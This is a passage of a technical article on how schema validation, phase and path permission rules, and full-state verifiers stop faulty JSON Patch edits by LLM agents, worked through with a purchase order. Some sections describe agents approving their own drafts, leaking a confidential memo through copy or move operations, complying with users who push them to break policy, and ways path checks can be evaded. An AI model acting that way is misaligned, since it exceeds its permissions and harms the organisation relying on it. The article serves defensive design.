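# Schema validation, phase and path permissions, and full-state verifiers: which check stops which faulty edit by an LLM agent

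## How an agent's edit reaches a document, and the ways it can be wrong

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which the model works through a task by choosing actions, such as searching files, calling other software or editing a document. Many of the documents agents edit, such as customer records, server configuration files and LaTeX projects, have a fixed structure. Other software reads these documents, so one wrong field can stop a service or cause the wrong goods to be shipped, and often nobody checks the edit before it takes effect. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found that even frontier models had damaged about a quarter of a document's content after 20 rounds of delegated editing.

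Developers therefore put software between the agent and the saved document to check each proposed edit and either save or refuse it. Schema validation compares data with a declared structure of fields, types and allowed values. Phase and path rules limit when an agent may write, and to which parts of the document. A full-state verifier works out the whole document that the edit would produce and tests conditions on it, for example that an invoice's total equals the sum of its lines. No single check stops every faulty edit. Which faulty edits a check stops depends on the form in which edits arrive and on what is wrong with them.

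### From instruction to commit

The cycle starts with an instruction from a user or another program. The software gives the model this instruction and the document, or the part of the document that the step needs. The model returns a patch, which is a list of operations, each with a specified location in the document. The current document, called the committed state, is still unchanged. The software applies the patch to a temporary copy of the whole document, and the result is the candidate state. If the checks pass, the software commits the edit by saving the candidate state. If a check fails, the software discards the copy.

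Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBoard*, write the decision out as a formula. In their system several agents work on one shared document, and a small deterministic program, the kernel, is the only component that can change it. With S for the committed state, Δ for the patch, W for the locations this agent may write to, and Ŝ for the candidate state, the rule (in slightly simplified notation) is:

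```
Ŝ = Apply(S, Δ)
Accept = Syntax(Δ) ∧ Auth(Δ, W) ∧ (Ŝ ≠ ⊥) ∧ Valid(Ŝ) ∧ Inv(S, Δ, Ŝ)
```

The patch must have the right syntax, write only where the agent has permission, and apply without an error (⊥ stands for a failed application). The candidate state must fit the schema, and any invariants, which are further conditions that the designers registered, must hold. The arguments in the brackets show what information each test receives. The permission test receives only the patch and the list of permitted locations, so it cannot check whether a total still adds up. Only the last test receives the old document, the patch and the new document together.

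For each accepted patch, the kernel records which agent wrote it, what triggered the call, a hash (a short fingerprint) of what the agent saw, and a hash of the resulting state. For each rejected patch, it records the stage at which it failed and the reason, which the agent can receive before its next attempt. Commercial tools use a similar loop. In OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, a tool for editing code, the model emits patch operations, and the developer's application applies them and reports back.

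### Why the model proposes and code decides

The simplest design would have the model write the whole new file itself. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) tested this on manifests for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. Each of 83 tasks named one field and its correct new value, and two models attempted every task five times. Gemini 3.7 Flash produced a correct file in 2.4% of runs and changed something besides the named field in nearly all the others. Claude Sonnet 5 produced a correct file in 97.6% of runs, but on six tasks it succeeded on some attempts and damaged the file on others, usually by leaving out the named field.

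Diffs, which list the lines to remove and the lines to add, failed in a different way. A strict tool applied only 2.7% of Claude Sonnet 5's diffs, mostly because the line numbers were wrong. GNU patch, a standard tool that tolerates such errors, applied 96.4%, but about one in seven of those landed in the wrong place or corrupted a neighbouring value with no error message. A third tool, which ignored line numbers and required a unique match on content, misplaced none but applied only 67.5%.

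In Davineni's alternative, the model names the resource, the field and the new value, and about 150 lines of ordinary code find the exact characters and replace them. All 415 runs were correct. They tested only the application step, since the code was given the right field and value, and around 80 of the 83 tasks were in one file. The division of labour is still sound, because a model is fairly good at deciding what to change and less dependable at reproducing everything that should stay the same.

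One reason to give a deterministic check the final decision is that it returns the same result for the same input, however the agent justifies its edit. *AllPath* (2026), which describes a deployed trading agent, calls deterministic gates "the only verifiers that cannot be persuaded". *Mnemosyne* (2026) treats agent workflows like database transactions. Its guarantees do not depend on who proposes a change, so a team can swap the model without redoing the checks.

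However, code enforces only the rules somebody wrote down. Bai and Cai (2026), in *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates*, acknowledge that their verifier doesn't check whether the rules themselves are correct, so it enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a good one. A model can also fabricate a wrong value that breaks no rule.

### JSON, JSON Pointer and JSON Patch

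JSON is a text format for structured data. An object, in braces, holds named members. An array, in square brackets, holds an ordered list of elements. Any other value is a string, a number, true, false or null.

To change one value, a program has to name its location. The usual notation comes from Bryan, Zyp and Nottingham (2013), in *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Pointer*, the internet standard RFC 6901. A pointer is a series of names, each with a slash in front, that leads from the top of the document down to a value: `/approval/status` means the member `status` inside the member `approval`. Array elements count from zero, so the first line of an order is `/lines/0` and the second is `/lines/1`. A hyphen in place of the number stands for the position after the last element. The empty string points to the whole document. (A lone slash does not: it points to a member whose name is empty.)

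A slash in a name is written as `~1` and a tilde as `~0`. In a LaTeX project stored as JSON, with file names as member names, the file `chapters/intro.tex` would have the pointer `/files/chapters~1intro.tex`. A permission check that compares the raw text without decoding it can get such a path wrong. The standard lets each application decide what to do when a pointer refers to a value that doesn't exist. It mentions programs that fill in a default value, which is risky in software meant to catch mistakes.

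*JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch* (Bryan and Nottingham, 2013), the standard also known as RFC 6902, defines an edit format that uses these pointers. A patch is an array of operations, each with an `op` member that gives one of six operation types and a `path` member that gives the target.

| Operation | Also needs | What it does | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add` | `value` | Creates an object member or inserts an array element; overwrites an object member that already exists | The containing object or array exists |
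| `remove` | – | Deletes the value at `path` | The location exists |
| `replace` | `value` | Puts a new value in place of the old one | The location exists |
| `move` | `from` | Deletes the value at `from` and adds it at `path` | `from` exists and does not contain `path` |
| `copy` | `from` | Adds the value found at `from` to `path` | `from` exists |
| `test` | `value` | Compares the value at `path` with the given one and changes nothing | The two are equal |

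Some of this behaviour is easy to overlook. An `add` can destroy data because it overwrites an existing member without raising an error, and an `add` at the empty path replaces the entire document. A `move` changes the document in two places. A `copy` inserts a value that does not appear in the patch text. A `test` treats the numbers 40 and 40.0 as equal, but not the number 40 and the string "40".

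Operations run in order, each on the result of the one before. After a patch removes `/lines/0`, the old second line moves to `/lines/0`, and any later operation has to use the new numbering. If one operation fails, the whole patch fails. Over HTTP, the PATCH request is atomic, so a failure leaves the document unchanged. A program that applies patches itself gets the same protection from the temporary copy.

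AG-UI, a protocol for keeping an agent and a user interface in step, sends changes to their shared state as JSON Patch. In *JSON Whisperer*, Duanis, Greenstein-Messica and Habba (2025) had models edit film scenes stored as JSON. With worked examples in the prompt and an easier way to address lists, patches came within 5% of the quality of full rewrites and used 31% fewer output tokens. For GPT-4o mini, the smaller model, the examples raised the share of patches that applied without an error from 74% to 98%. Some systems allow only part of the format. PatchBoard's agents may normally use only `add`, `replace` and `test`, and only privileged roles can get `remove`.

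### The purchase order

One small document is enough to compare the checks. It is a purchase order that a company is still drafting:

```json
{
  "phase": "draft",
  "lines": [
    { "id": "L1", "quantity": 2, "unit_price": 40, "amount": 80 },
    { "id": "L2", "quantity": 1, "unit_price": 120, "amount": 120 }
  ],
  "total": 200,
  "note": "",
  "approval": { "status": "pending" },
  "internal": { "memo": "We would accept a price of up to 45 for L1." }
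}
```

The phase is the stage the workflow has reached. While the order is in draft, the agent may write to `/lines`, `/total`, `/note` and `/phase`, and may read everything except `/internal`, which holds a confidential memo that would be useful to the supplier.

The instruction is to raise the quantity of L1 to 3. A correct patch needs three operations, because the line's amount and the order's total both depend on the quantity:

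```json
[
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/lines/0/quantity", "value": 3 },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/lines/0/amount", "value": 120 },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/total", "value": 240 }
]
```

### Eight faulty edits

Each of the following patches is well-formed JSON Patch and applies without error. Edits 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 contain the three correct operations and something extra.

1. The patch sets the quantity of L1 to the string "three" instead of the number 3. The amount and the total are correct.
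2. The patch also sets `/approval/status` to "approved", although the order is still in draft.
3. The patch also sets `/phase` to "review" and then, in its next operation, sets `/approval/status` to "approved". The order goes from draft to approved in one commit.
4. The patch also copies the confidential memo into the note, with a `copy` operation from `/internal/memo` to `/note`. The model need not have seen the memo, since the software fetches the text while applying the patch.
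5. The quantity becomes 3 and the amount 120, but the total stays at 200.
6. Somebody gave the model the whole document, memo included, and the patch writes the memo's text into the note as an ordinary `replace`.
7. The patch changes L2 instead of L1: quantity 3, amount 360, total 440. All the sums are right.
8. The agent read the order while the note was empty. A colleague has since written "Deliver to the rear entrance" there. The agent's patch replaces the note with "Quantity of L1 raised to 3", and the colleague's sentence disappears.

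The forgotten total in edit 5 is a common mistake. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) gave six models a local change to make in invoices, shopping carts, project schedules and similar JSON records, then compared their patches with patches that human annotators had checked. Given both the record and the conversation that produced it, the models got between 68.3% and 93.0% of the records exactly right. For most prompting methods tested, most errors were necessary changes that the model left out, rather than needless changes or wrong values. Every model did worse with the record alone than with the conversation alone. Some dependencies evidently existed only in what the user had said earlier, so code that reads only the document cannot check them.

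Edit 7 can come from miscounting. A model that counts from one will write `/lines/1` for the first line and hit the second. Duanis and colleagues saw models confuse counting from zero with counting from one, and lose track of positions after a removal. They turned each list into an object whose elements have fixed two-letter names, and stored the order separately. On list-editing tasks, this raised GPT-4o mini's score for choosing the right operations and paths from 0.52 to 0.75 (1 is perfect). GPT-4o mini is an old and small model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current ones. Agents still change the wrong part of a document, though. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of agents on Word documents, records altered text and stray formatting outside the target.

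The test cases that Bai and Cai wrote by hand for business, medical, scientific and software workflows include close parallels to the approvals and the leaked memo. In a marketing case, a model's patch approved a campaign and scheduled its delivery in one step, before the workflow allowed it. In a finance case, a model that could see a customer's personal data copied it into a field where it did not belong. The parallel to edit 4 is a patch that copies a hidden deployment key into a public field. No model produced this patch during the test. Bai and Cai submitted it directly to see how each check would handle a patch that an attacker had tampered with.

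Edit 8 differs from the rest because the patch may have been correct when the model wrote it. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, in which a well-formed proposal can become invalid before the commit because the surrounding state has changed. The trading agent in *AllPath* faces the same risk when it revises its own trading rules, so its proposal is void if the rules file differs by even one byte from the version the agent started from.

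## Schema validation: checking the form of an edit

Schema validation is good at catching mistakes like Edit 1, which gives its quantity as a word. But developers use the term for several checks that run at different times and on different data, and a system can easily have one without the others.

### Constrained decoding, patch validation and document validation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from candidates with different probabilities. In constrained decoding, software removes every candidate that could not lead to text of the required form, and the model picks from the rest. If a number has to follow `"value":`, the model cannot begin the value with a quotation mark. Model providers offer constrained decoding as "structured output" or a JSON Schema mode.

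Once the model has finished, patch validation code checks that the text is a valid JSON Patch and that each operation has every member it needs.

Document validation checks the whole candidate state against the document's schema. A patch can pass the previous check and fail this one:

```json
[{ "op": "replace", "path": "/lines/0/quantity", "value": "three" }]
```

JSON Patch allows any JSON value in `value`, so this patch is well-formed, but the purchase order it produces has a string where a number belongs. A stricter patch format could require a `replace` on a quantity to carry a number. That rule would not catch a `copy` from `/note` to `/lines/0/quantity`, which puts a string in the same place although the patch itself contains no value. Applying the patch and validating the result is simpler than catching every such case from the patch alone, which would require the patch format to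 repeat most of the document's schema, path by path.

Validation is still useful when the provider promises valid output, partly because decoding engines first translate the schema into a grammar, and the translation can lose rules. *DConstrain* (2026) audited 305 schemas that its own compiler had rejected. For 124 of them, XGrammar, a constrained decoding engine, accepted complete JSON that broke the original schema. In one case the schema required an object and the engine accepted a bare 0. These were awkward schemas, so the audit doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary ones.

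The code around the model can fail too. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini 5,400 times through six Python setups and revalidated every output in their own code. Three setups produced valid output at least 99.8% of the time. The plainest setup, which relied on the provider's JSON Schema mode, did so 38.8% of the time. On three of the five tasks, exactly a third of its outputs were valid, and it scored 100% in a small follow-up, so whole repetitions probably failed for some technical reason. A final validation step also catches this kind of fault.

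### A schema for the purchase order

JSON Schema is a language, itself written in JSON, for describing which JSON documents are acceptable. The IETF's *JSON Schema Working Group Charter* (2026) notes that many standards bodies and commercial products rely on it, although it has never become an official internet standard of the RFC series. A short schema for the purchase order looks like this:

```json
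{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["phase", "lines", "total", "note", "approval", "internal"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "phase": { "enum": ["draft", "review"] },
    "lines": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 1,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "required": ["id", "quantity", "unit_price", "amount"],
        "additionalProperties": false,
        "properties": {
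          "id": { "type": "string" },
          "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
          "unit_price": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 },
          "amount": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 }
        }
      }
    },
    "total": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 },
    "note": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 },
    "approval": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["status"],
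      "additionalProperties": false,
      "properties": { "status": { "enum": ["pending", "approved"] } }
    },
    "internal": { "type": "object" }
  }
}
```

The keyword `enum` lists the allowed values, `minimum` sets a lower limit, and `"additionalProperties": false` bans fields that the schema doesn't name. In the 2020 edition of JSON Schema, "integer" covers any number without a fractional part, so 3.0 passes as a quantity.

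Fields are optional unless the schema's author writes `required`, and the agent can invent new ones unless the author bans extra fields. Misspelled keywords are worse, because the current draft of the standard, *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), treats a schema that contains only unknown keywords as an empty schema, which accepts everything. A field whose only rule is `"minimun": 1` therefore accepts any value. The `format` keyword, which can label a string as a date, is mainly a comment for other software, and a validator need not enforce it.

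JSON Schema also has conditionals. This one, added at the top level, requires a draft order to be pending:

```json
"if": { "properties": { "phase": { "const": "draft" } } },
"then": { "properties": { "approval": {
  "properties": { "status": { "const": "pending" } } } } }
```

### What JSON Schema cannot express

The designers deliberately kept validation simple. According to Dusseault and colleagues, a validator evaluates each part of the schema independently against the location it applies to, and most keywords need no data from elsewhere in the document. The result must depend only on the schema and the document.

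A schema therefore cannot check the sum in edit 5. Checking that the total equals the sum of the amounts means adding values from several places and comparing the result with the total, and the standard has no keyword for that. The conditional above links two fields, but only by comparing each with a constant in the schema.

References between records have the same problem. If each line named a supplier from a list elsewhere in the order, the schema could require a supplier number in the right format, but not one that appears in that list. Even duplicate line numbers can pass validation, because the keyword `uniqueItems` compares whole elements and treats two lines called L1 with different quantities as different.

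A validator also receives only one document. It cannot detect that a price has changed, because it has no old price to compare, and it cannot identify who proposed the edit. It also cannot distinguish a note that a colleague typed from the same words copied from the confidential memo, because identical documents must get identical results.

Developers can define custom keywords, including one that sums amounts, but other validators may not support them. Writing the code for a summing keyword also means building a small full-state verifier.

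### Edits 1, 2 and 5

Edit 1 fails schema validation because the value at `/lines/0/quantity` is a string instead of an integer. The software discards the whole patch, including the correct amount and total.

Edit 2, which approves a draft order, passes the original schema because "approved" is an allowed status. With the conditional added, the schema rejects the edit because the candidate state is a draft with an approved status. So a schema can stop this edit if someone thought to include the rule.

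The same conditional does not stop edit 3, which moves the order to review before approving it. The validator therefore receives an approved order in review, which is a legitimate combination. The conditional also does not stop the agent from approving an order that is already in review, though perhaps only a manager should be able to do that.

Edit 5 passes with or without the conditional because the total is still 200, which is a non-negative number. A narrower range wouldn't help, because 200 is an ordinary total for an order. The designer could remove the stored total and have software calculate it when needed, so that nobody could forget to update it. That only works if no other program expects the field in the document.

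### How often valid output contains wrong values

The best measurements come from data extraction, in which a model reads a text and fills in a JSON record. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on this task. Each test has a source text, a question, a schema and a reference answer that people wrote and a language model cross-checked. The benchmark has 5,000 tests based on Wikipedia passages, 209 based on page images and 115 based on recorded meetings. The models received the pages and meetings as text, so the scores don't depend on image or speech recognition.

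The benchmark counts how many responses are valid JSON that fits the schema. It also calculates value accuracy, the share of individual values that match the reference exactly. A response that breaks the schema gets a value accuracy of zero.

| Source | Best value accuracy | Model | That model's responses that fit the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% |
| Images | 67.2% | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% |
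| Audio | 23.7% | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% |

GPT-5.4 fitted the schema in 99.9% of its text responses but got every value right in 48.6%. In one meeting, people discussed a product for customers aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded "25 to 35". Any schema for that field would probably accept the wrong answer.

Strict marking explains part of the gap. "First of December" counts as wrong if the reference is "December 1st", and so do correct list items in a different order. With partial credit for shared words, the best audio score rises to 46.4%. Singh and colleagues also turned reasoning off where they could, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. The comparison included their own model, Interfaze-Beta, which did not come first. Even so, many values were wrong and still passed validation.

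They then repeated the audio test on three models with the provider enforcing the schema. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the share of responses that fit the schema rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, and value accuracy rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. For GPT-5.4, the share of responses that fit the schema dropped from 86.9% to 80.8%, which is another reason to validate after generation.

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) is a larger test of enforcement, covering five prompting setups, 995 messages such as support tickets and sick-leave requests, and 23 models (22 open models and GPT-4o). The most useful comparison is between only putting the schema in the prompt and also enforcing it through the API. Enforcement cut failed outputs from 1,597 to 18 and missing fields or values from 2,879 to 1,169. But wrong values and extra fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652, and completely correct records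 fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646.

Some of that rise comes from how errors are counted. An unparseable output adds no wrong values to the total until enforcement repairs its form. But one mid-sized model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, fell from 433 perfect records to 364, so some good answers also got worse. The models in this test were mostly small and are now old.

In the more recent runs by Shapiro and colleagues, an automatic scorer flagged 642 of the 1,194 extraction outputs that fit the schema, compared with 9 of 737 summaries. People had not yet reviewed the flags. The rate evidently depends heavily on the task, and none of these figures carries over directly to an agent that changes three fields of an order. They do show that a high validity rate is very weak evidence that the values are right.

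### Whether enforcing the form makes the values worse

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that it should not, under certain conditions. Let Y* be the right answer and P(Y*) the probability that the model writes it without constraints. At each step t, let Zₜ be the share of probability that the model gives to permitted tokens. With the constraint, the probability becomes:

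```
P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)
```

Z is never greater than 1, so a constraint that permits the right answer never makes it less likely. Suppose a model would write the quantity as 3 half the time, as "three" 30% of the time and as 2 20% of the time. If the software rules out strings, Z is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The chance of 3 rises to about 71%, but the chance of 2 also rises, to about 29%, so some errors that schema validation would have caught are replaced by a wrong number that it accepts.

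Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured this shift in models with under 3 billion parameters. Enforcing the schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100%, but valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, which the formula does not allow for. In a calendar task, the output was always valid JSON with or without enforcement, yet enforcement cut correct bookings from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the failures were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

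The proof assumes the same prompt, expected format and prior reasoning. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format equal, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation, and they attribute earlier losses to unequal comparisons. Ray's calendar task required the same object in both versions, so unequal comparisons do not easily explain its result. The effect varies by model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured an accuracy loss of 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Ray and Nguyen's team agree that a model often does better if it reasons in free text before writing the constrained output. For an editing agent, that means constraining the patch but not the reasoning before it, then comparing results with and without the constraint on the model in use.

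### Where tighter schemas help and where they stop

Schema validation can enforce a rule only if the schema contains it, and many rules are written only in the documentation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, examined 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions and found that just 15.2% had any constraint that software could check. They then sent faulty requests to live services. All 111 requests that broke a rule in the schema produced an error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently, typically with an empty or unfiltered result that looked normal.

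One search service accepted 18 department names, but its description mentioned only "executive", as an example. Twelve models tried to use that field and failed on all 88 attempts. After Li and colleagues put the accepted names into an `enum`, there were no failures in 89 attempts. The list helped the models choose a legal value, and it let the validator reject anything else with a message naming the legal options. (The team has ties to the company whose validator they used.)

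Tighter rules help during generation too. On a puzzle whose answer always had four letters, Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcing the length improved results more than enforcing JSON alone. In their tests, such rules improved results by up to 17.4%. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) got better JSON from a grammar built for the specific schema than from a general JSON grammar.

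For the purchase order, an upper limit of 500 on quantities would stop an edit that mistakenly changed 3 to 3,000, but not one that changed 3 to 4, and it would reject a genuine order for 600. A rule that excludes the right answer can also lead a model to give a wrong one. In the *SilentProbe* tests, a car-search service described its condition field as "used or new", although it also accepted certified pre-owned cars. When the models were asked for certified cars, they chose "used" all 23 times.

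Enforcing a schema also doesn't ensure that a small model completes its task. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that enforcement completely fixed receipt prices written as strings. But in another task, the instruction called for a web search and an email, while the schema required only one or more calls, and the smallest model kept leaving out the email. A different model included the email once the schema was enforced, but its text was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

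A developer could try the same approach on edit 5 by requiring every patch that changes a quantity to include an operation on `/total`. The model could no longer leave the total out, but it could still write 200, and the patch would pass.

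## Phase and path rules: limiting when and where an agent may write

A schema applies to the finished document, while phase and path rules apply to the edit. These rules depend on the workflow's current stage and the locations the patch writes to, so they can stop an agent from approving its own draft even when an approved order is a valid document.

### A workflow as a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine describes a workflow as a fixed set of states and a list of permitted transitions between them. For a document, the states are its phases. The designer also lists the steps each phase allows, such as editing the lines or recording an approval, and the software refuses any step not on the current phase's list.

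The purchase order in this example has two phases, draft and review, and can move from either one to the other. The agent edits the order during draft and records the manager's decision during review. Nobody may change the order's lines during review, so the manager approves the same order that the supplier later receives.

A path access-control list adds the locations. It contains prefixes that a step or role may write to, and the entry `/lines` covers everything inside `/lines`. Combining the two gives this table for the agent:

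| Phase before the edit | Steps allowed | Paths the agent may write to | Phase after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| draft | edit the order, submit it for review | `/lines`, `/total`, `/note`, `/phase` | draft or review |
| review | record the decision, return the order to draft | `/approval/status`, `/note`, `/phase` | review or draft |

The software uses the table for two checks. The path check requires an entry in the current phase's row to cover every location the patch changes. The transition check compares the phases before and after the edit with the table's last column. The transition check is necessary because the path list allows the agent to write to `/phase` but doesn't restrict the value. If the company added a third phase, "ordered", that could only follow review, the transition check would stop an agent from moving a draft straight to "ordered".

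The agent may not write to any path missing from the list, including `/internal` and any field added to the document later. A company with several agents would keep a separate table for each role, and might let only a manager's account write to `/approval/status`. When one agent delegates a task to another, Bai and Cai require the helper's write scope to lie inside the delegating agent's scope, so delegation cannot widen permissions.

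### Comparing paths

The path check should read the parsed patch rather than its raw text. In JSON, `"/\u0061pproval/status"` and `"/approval/status"` are the same string, so a text search for forbidden paths would miss the first. The check and the code that applies the patch should also use the same parsed copy. An operation is allowed only one `path` member, but JSON parsers handle duplicates differently, so if an operation has two, separate parsers could pick different paths.

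The software then splits each pointer at the slashes and decodes each piece. It has to split first, because otherwise the decoded slash in `chapters~1intro.tex` would cut the file name in two. Bryan and colleagues specify that `~1` is decoded to a slash first, and then `~0` to a tilde. In the opposite order, `~01` would become a slash when it should become `~1`.

The result is a list of segments. An entry covers a target if the target's list starts with all of the entry's segments:

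```
/lines              → ["lines"]
/lines/0/quantity   → ["lines", "0", "quantity"]    covered by /lines
/lines_archive/0    → ["lines_archive", "0"]        not covered by /lines
```

A plain string comparison would allow a write to `/lines_archive/0` under an entry for `/lines`, because the path begins with that text. An empty entry has no segments and matches every path, so a blank entry left in a configuration file by mistake gives the agent access to the whole document.

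In the LaTeX project, each file's full path is a single segment, so the entry `/files/chapters` doesn't cover `/files/chapters~1intro.tex`. To allow writes to just one folder, a designer needs either nested objects for folders or a separate rule for file names. That rule has to reject names like `chapters/../main.tex`, which point outside the folder once the software saves the project to disk.

**Parents.** Replacing a parent writes all of its children. During review the agent may write to `/approval/status`, but that entry does not cover this operation:

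```json
{ "op": "replace", "path": "/approval", "value": { "status": "approved" } }
```

The refusal is right even though `/approval` has only one field today, because the operation would erase an approver's name or a date if somebody added one later. Lists of forbidden paths often miss this case. Under the rule "anything except `/approval/status`", the target `/approval` is not inside the forbidden entry, so a simple check allows the write. A forbidden entry has to match both when the target is inside it and when it is inside the target. Bai and Cai use a similar two-way test to decide whether two steps can safely run in either order, in which a write to `/user` conflicts with a write to `/user/name`.

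**Moves.** A `move` deletes the value at `from`, so Bai and Cai's verifier requires permission to write to both locations. Without that requirement, an agent could submit this during draft:

```json
{ "op": "move", "from": "/internal/memo", "path": "/note" }
```

The agent is allowed to write to the note, and the purchase order's schema accepts an `/internal` object without a memo. The patch would publish the confidential memo and delete the original.

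**Array positions.** Suppose the agent may write only to `/lines/0`, which holds L1, and submits this patch:

```json
[
  { "op": "remove", "path": "/lines/0" },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/lines/0/quantity", "value": 3 }
]
```

Permission for `/lines/0` covers both paths. But the removal moves L2 to `/lines/0`, so the patch deletes L1 and then changes L2. When Bai and Cai test whether steps can run in either order, they count inserting, removing or moving an array element as a write to the whole array. The same rule works here, because the `remove` would need permission for `/lines` and the check would refuse the patch. The rule also covers appending a line at `/lines/-`, which is an insertion. Another solution is to give the elements permanent names, as Duanis and colleagues did, so that L1's location never changes.

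JSON Pointer has no wildcards, and an asterisk in a pointer is an ordinary character. To allow changes to the quantity of any line, a designer needs a separate notation for the list of allowed paths, such as `/lines/*/quantity`, where the asterisk stands for exactly one segment.

Some entries also depend on values, such as "lines with an amount under 100". In the purchase order, this covers L1 at 80 but not L2 at 120. The software should work out the covered locations once, from the committed state, before it applies any part of the patch. If it re-evaluated the rule after every operation, L1 would drop off the list partway through the correct edit, which raises L1's amount to 120. Bai and Cai's tool does not certify two steps as safe to reorder if either has such an entry, because one step could change which locations the other may write to.

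### Edits 2 and 3

The draft row allows the three correct operations in edit 2 but not the write to `/approval/status`, so the software refuses the whole patch. Unlike the schema, the path check needs no rule about the value, so it would also refuse a write of "pending".

Whether the path check stops edit 3, which submits and approves the order in one patch, depends on where the software looks up the phase:

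| Operation in edit 3 | Phase read from the committed state | Phase read again before each operation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `/lines/0/quantity` | draft, allowed | draft, allowed |
| Replace `/lines/0/amount` | draft, allowed | draft, allowed |
| Replace `/total` | draft, allowed | draft, allowed |
| Set `/phase` to "review" | draft, allowed | draft, allowed |
| Set `/approval/status` to "approved" | draft, refused | review, allowed |

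The transition check doesn't help, because going from draft to review is legitimate. The mistake is easy to make because the code that applies a patch updates a temporary copy as it goes, and a permission function that reads the phase from that copy gets the value the agent has just written.

Reading the phase once from the finished candidate state is no better. It would stop edit 3, but only because the lines cannot change during review. A patch with just the last two operations of edit 3 would pass. It would also refuse a correct patch that updates the quantity and submits the order for review together. The check must therefore read the phase from the committed state. A stricter design removes `/phase` from the agent's list and provides a separate command that submits an order and changes nothing else.

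### Faulty edits that these rules accept

When implemented correctly, the rules reliably stop the writes they cover. In Bai and Cai's tests, no identified wrong-phase or out-of-scope write got past them. But the path check does not examine values. Edit 1, which writes the quantity as a word, passes because the agent may write to that field, and only the schema stops it. In one of Bai and Cai's customer-support cases, a patch put the wrong risk label in the right field, which neither the path check nor the schema would catch.

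Edit 4, which copies the confidential memo, passes because a `copy` writes only to its `path` and the agent may write to `/note`. If the model had used `move`, the check would have rejected the patch because `move` would delete the memo. Bai and Cai submitted nine patches that used hidden locations as sources, and phase and path rules accepted eight of them. Stopping these patches requires a source scope, a separate list of locations that operations may read or copy from.

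Edit 5, which doesn't update the total, also passes. A path list limits where a patch may write, but it can't require the patch to write anywhere. A list that is too narrow can cause this fault. If the designer had left `/total` off the draft row, the software would reject the correct patch and accept the one that leaves the total wrong.

Edit 7 passes the path rule because it changes L2 instead of L1, and both are inside `/lines`. The software could narrow the write scope to L1 for this one task, for example if the user had clicked on that line before typing the new quantity. If the user only types an instruction, something first has to work out which line they mean, and if that is another model, it can make the same mistake. Edits 6 and 8 also pass, because the agent has permission to write to `/note`.

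### Rules about earlier actions

A plain state machine stores only the current phase, so it can't enforce a rule such as "read an order before changing it", which depends on what the agent did earlier, unless the designer adds phases. Draft would have to be split into "draft, unread" and "draft, read", and with ten orders there would be 2¹⁰ (1,024) combinations of read and unread. Temporal rules avoid this by referring to the history of actions, usually a list of the agent's tool calls with their arguments and results.

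Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C with a small language for such rules. In that language, "read before changing" and "submit at most once" could look like this (with `¬` for "not"):

```
Before(update_order(id = a), True, read_order(id = b), a == b)
¬Seq(submit_order(id = a), True, submit_order(id = b), a == b)
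```

`Before` requires at least one read of an order before an update to it, and `True` applies this rule to all updates. `Seq` holds if one call follows another, so its negation allows only one submission per order.

Any earlier read satisfies the `Before` rule, however old it is. In edit 8, the agent read the order just before a colleague changed the note, so the rule would not stop the agent from erasing the colleague's sentence. An "at most once" rule should count only successful submissions. If it also counts failed attempts, a network error leaves the agent unable to try again.

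Other rules require something to happen eventually, such as reading a file back after writing it. Software can block a call that would break a "before" or "at most once" rule, but it can't enforce an "eventually" rule this way, because the agent might still comply and a violation is certain only when the run ends.

### Checking each call before it runs

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and translates the history and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then checks whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C blocks the call. With open models, it then discards the call's tokens and generates a replacement, but it has to prompt commercial models again because they don't give access to token probabilities. A rule can also check current data, such as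 whether an order belongs to the logged-in customer.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. With Agent-C, every run followed the rules for all five models. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 93% of retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks. In 17 extra retail tasks, the user tried to get the agent to break the policy. The agent carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

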